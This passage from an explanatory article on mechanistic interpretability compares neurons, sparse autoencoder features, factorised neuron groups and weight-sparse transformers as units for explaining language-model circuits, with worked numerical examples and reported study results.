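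Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023 but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Some of the increase must come from better tools, but a looser standard could also contribute. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata called the Qwen audit preliminary and promised a technical paper.

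### Problems with sparse autoencoders

Much of the renewed interest in neurons comes from dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE only approximates a layer's activity, so a circuit built from its features either omits the remaining error or includes it as a node that nobody can interpret. Neuron activations have no such error because the model computes them directly.

SAE features also change with the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, one feature of a small SAE corresponds to a cluster of narrower features in a larger one. A related fault, absorption, results from the penalty on active features. Suppose text about algebra activates two perpendicular directions of equal strength, one for mathematics in general and one for algebra. With a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single algebra feature that points along the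 sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty proportional to √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a mathematics feature that does not activate on algebra. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this feature would see only mathematics and would not notice that algebra was missing.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features miss relevant text. They had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then measured how often the feature responded. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate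 a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for a control set of real examples, so poor passages were not the cause of the misses. In SAEs with more features, each feature responded to a smaller share of the new passages on average.

There is also no canonical dictionary of features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey for general readers, notes that different teams mapping the same model reported different features. Teams that study a model's neurons at least start with the same set of units.

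Supporters of SAEs can reply that a fixed list of neurons is not much use if the neurons are hard to understand. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits can match SAE circuits in size, but did not show that their parts are easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues had already found features more interpretable than neurons in all three of their comparisons.

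The sensitivity results are also less damaging than they seem. Tian and colleagues found that only 6% of the highly interpretable features missed half or more of the new passages, though they had first excluded the roughly 80% of sampled features that were too rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in neurons, which often failed to fire on text that fitted their descriptions.

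In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs a valuable tool. But that December, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

### Building features out of neuron groups

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, took a middle course between neurons and SAEs. They looked for groups of neurons that are active together. Put a layer's activations into a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token of text. The method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, approximates this table as a product:

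A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z gives one group's weight for each neuron, and the method keeps only the largest weights. Each column of Y gives the strength of every group on one token. These strengths cannot be negative, so groups can be added to the activity but not subtracted from it.

Suppose one group has weights of 2, 0 and 1 on three neurons, and another has weights of 0, 3 and 1. If a token activates the first group at strength 1 and the second at 0.5, the three activations are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The third neuron belongs to both groups, so we can't tell from its activation alone which group is active.

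Shafran and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They had a language model describe each group of neurons, then compared the group's response to five sentences that fitted the description with its response to five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. This test is easy to pass, but publicly available SAEs did about equally well, and SAEs of the same size as the factorisation did worse. In steering tests, the groups outperformed both SAE features and directions found with labelled examples. However, each feature's score was its best result across several steering strengths and both signs.

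Groups for different weekdays share a core of neurons, and each group also has neurons that promote or suppress its own day. If these groups are typical, a single core neuron represents only "weekday", and it takes the whole group to represent "Tuesday". Applying the method again to its own output merges the groups for JavaScript and Python into one for programming, which is the reverse of feature splitting.

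Factorisation shares some of the problems of SAEs. The product ZY only approximates A, so there is still reconstruction error, although Arora and colleagues describe the method as free of it. The researchers also choose the number of groups, between 100 and 400 in these experiments, and the procedure starts from random values. A different number of groups or different starting values can therefore produce different groups, and the method provides no way to tell which set is right.

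### Training networks to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models whose neurons have few connections, rather than looking for better units in an existing model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

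The sparsity constraint also makes the neuron axes more privileged. A rotation would leave few zeros in a weight matrix that was mostly zeros, so the model would need many more nonzero weights to use rotated axes. This applies even to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis in an ordinary transformer.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss below a target. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

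One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

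Another circuit detects whether a list in the code is nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and classifies the list as nested if the average is high. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it fails on long lists, and found that ordinary models of similar ability fail in the same way. A correct prediction about a new kind of input is better evidence for an interpretation than a high faithfulness score like those of Arora and colleagues, who tested their circuits on new sentences built from the same templates.

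Even in these models, a neuron can have roles outside a given circuit. When Gao and colleagues examined nodes from the quotation-mark circuit across all the training data, some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. The circuit's two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need a lot of compute to train and run for what they can do, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Interpreting each of three circuits also took the researchers about a day, even though they had chosen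 circuits that looked simple.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. If this works at scale, the sparse model could be an interpretable substitute for the dense one. The bridges would then need to be tested as an SAE is, because anything they fail to translate would be missing from the explanation.
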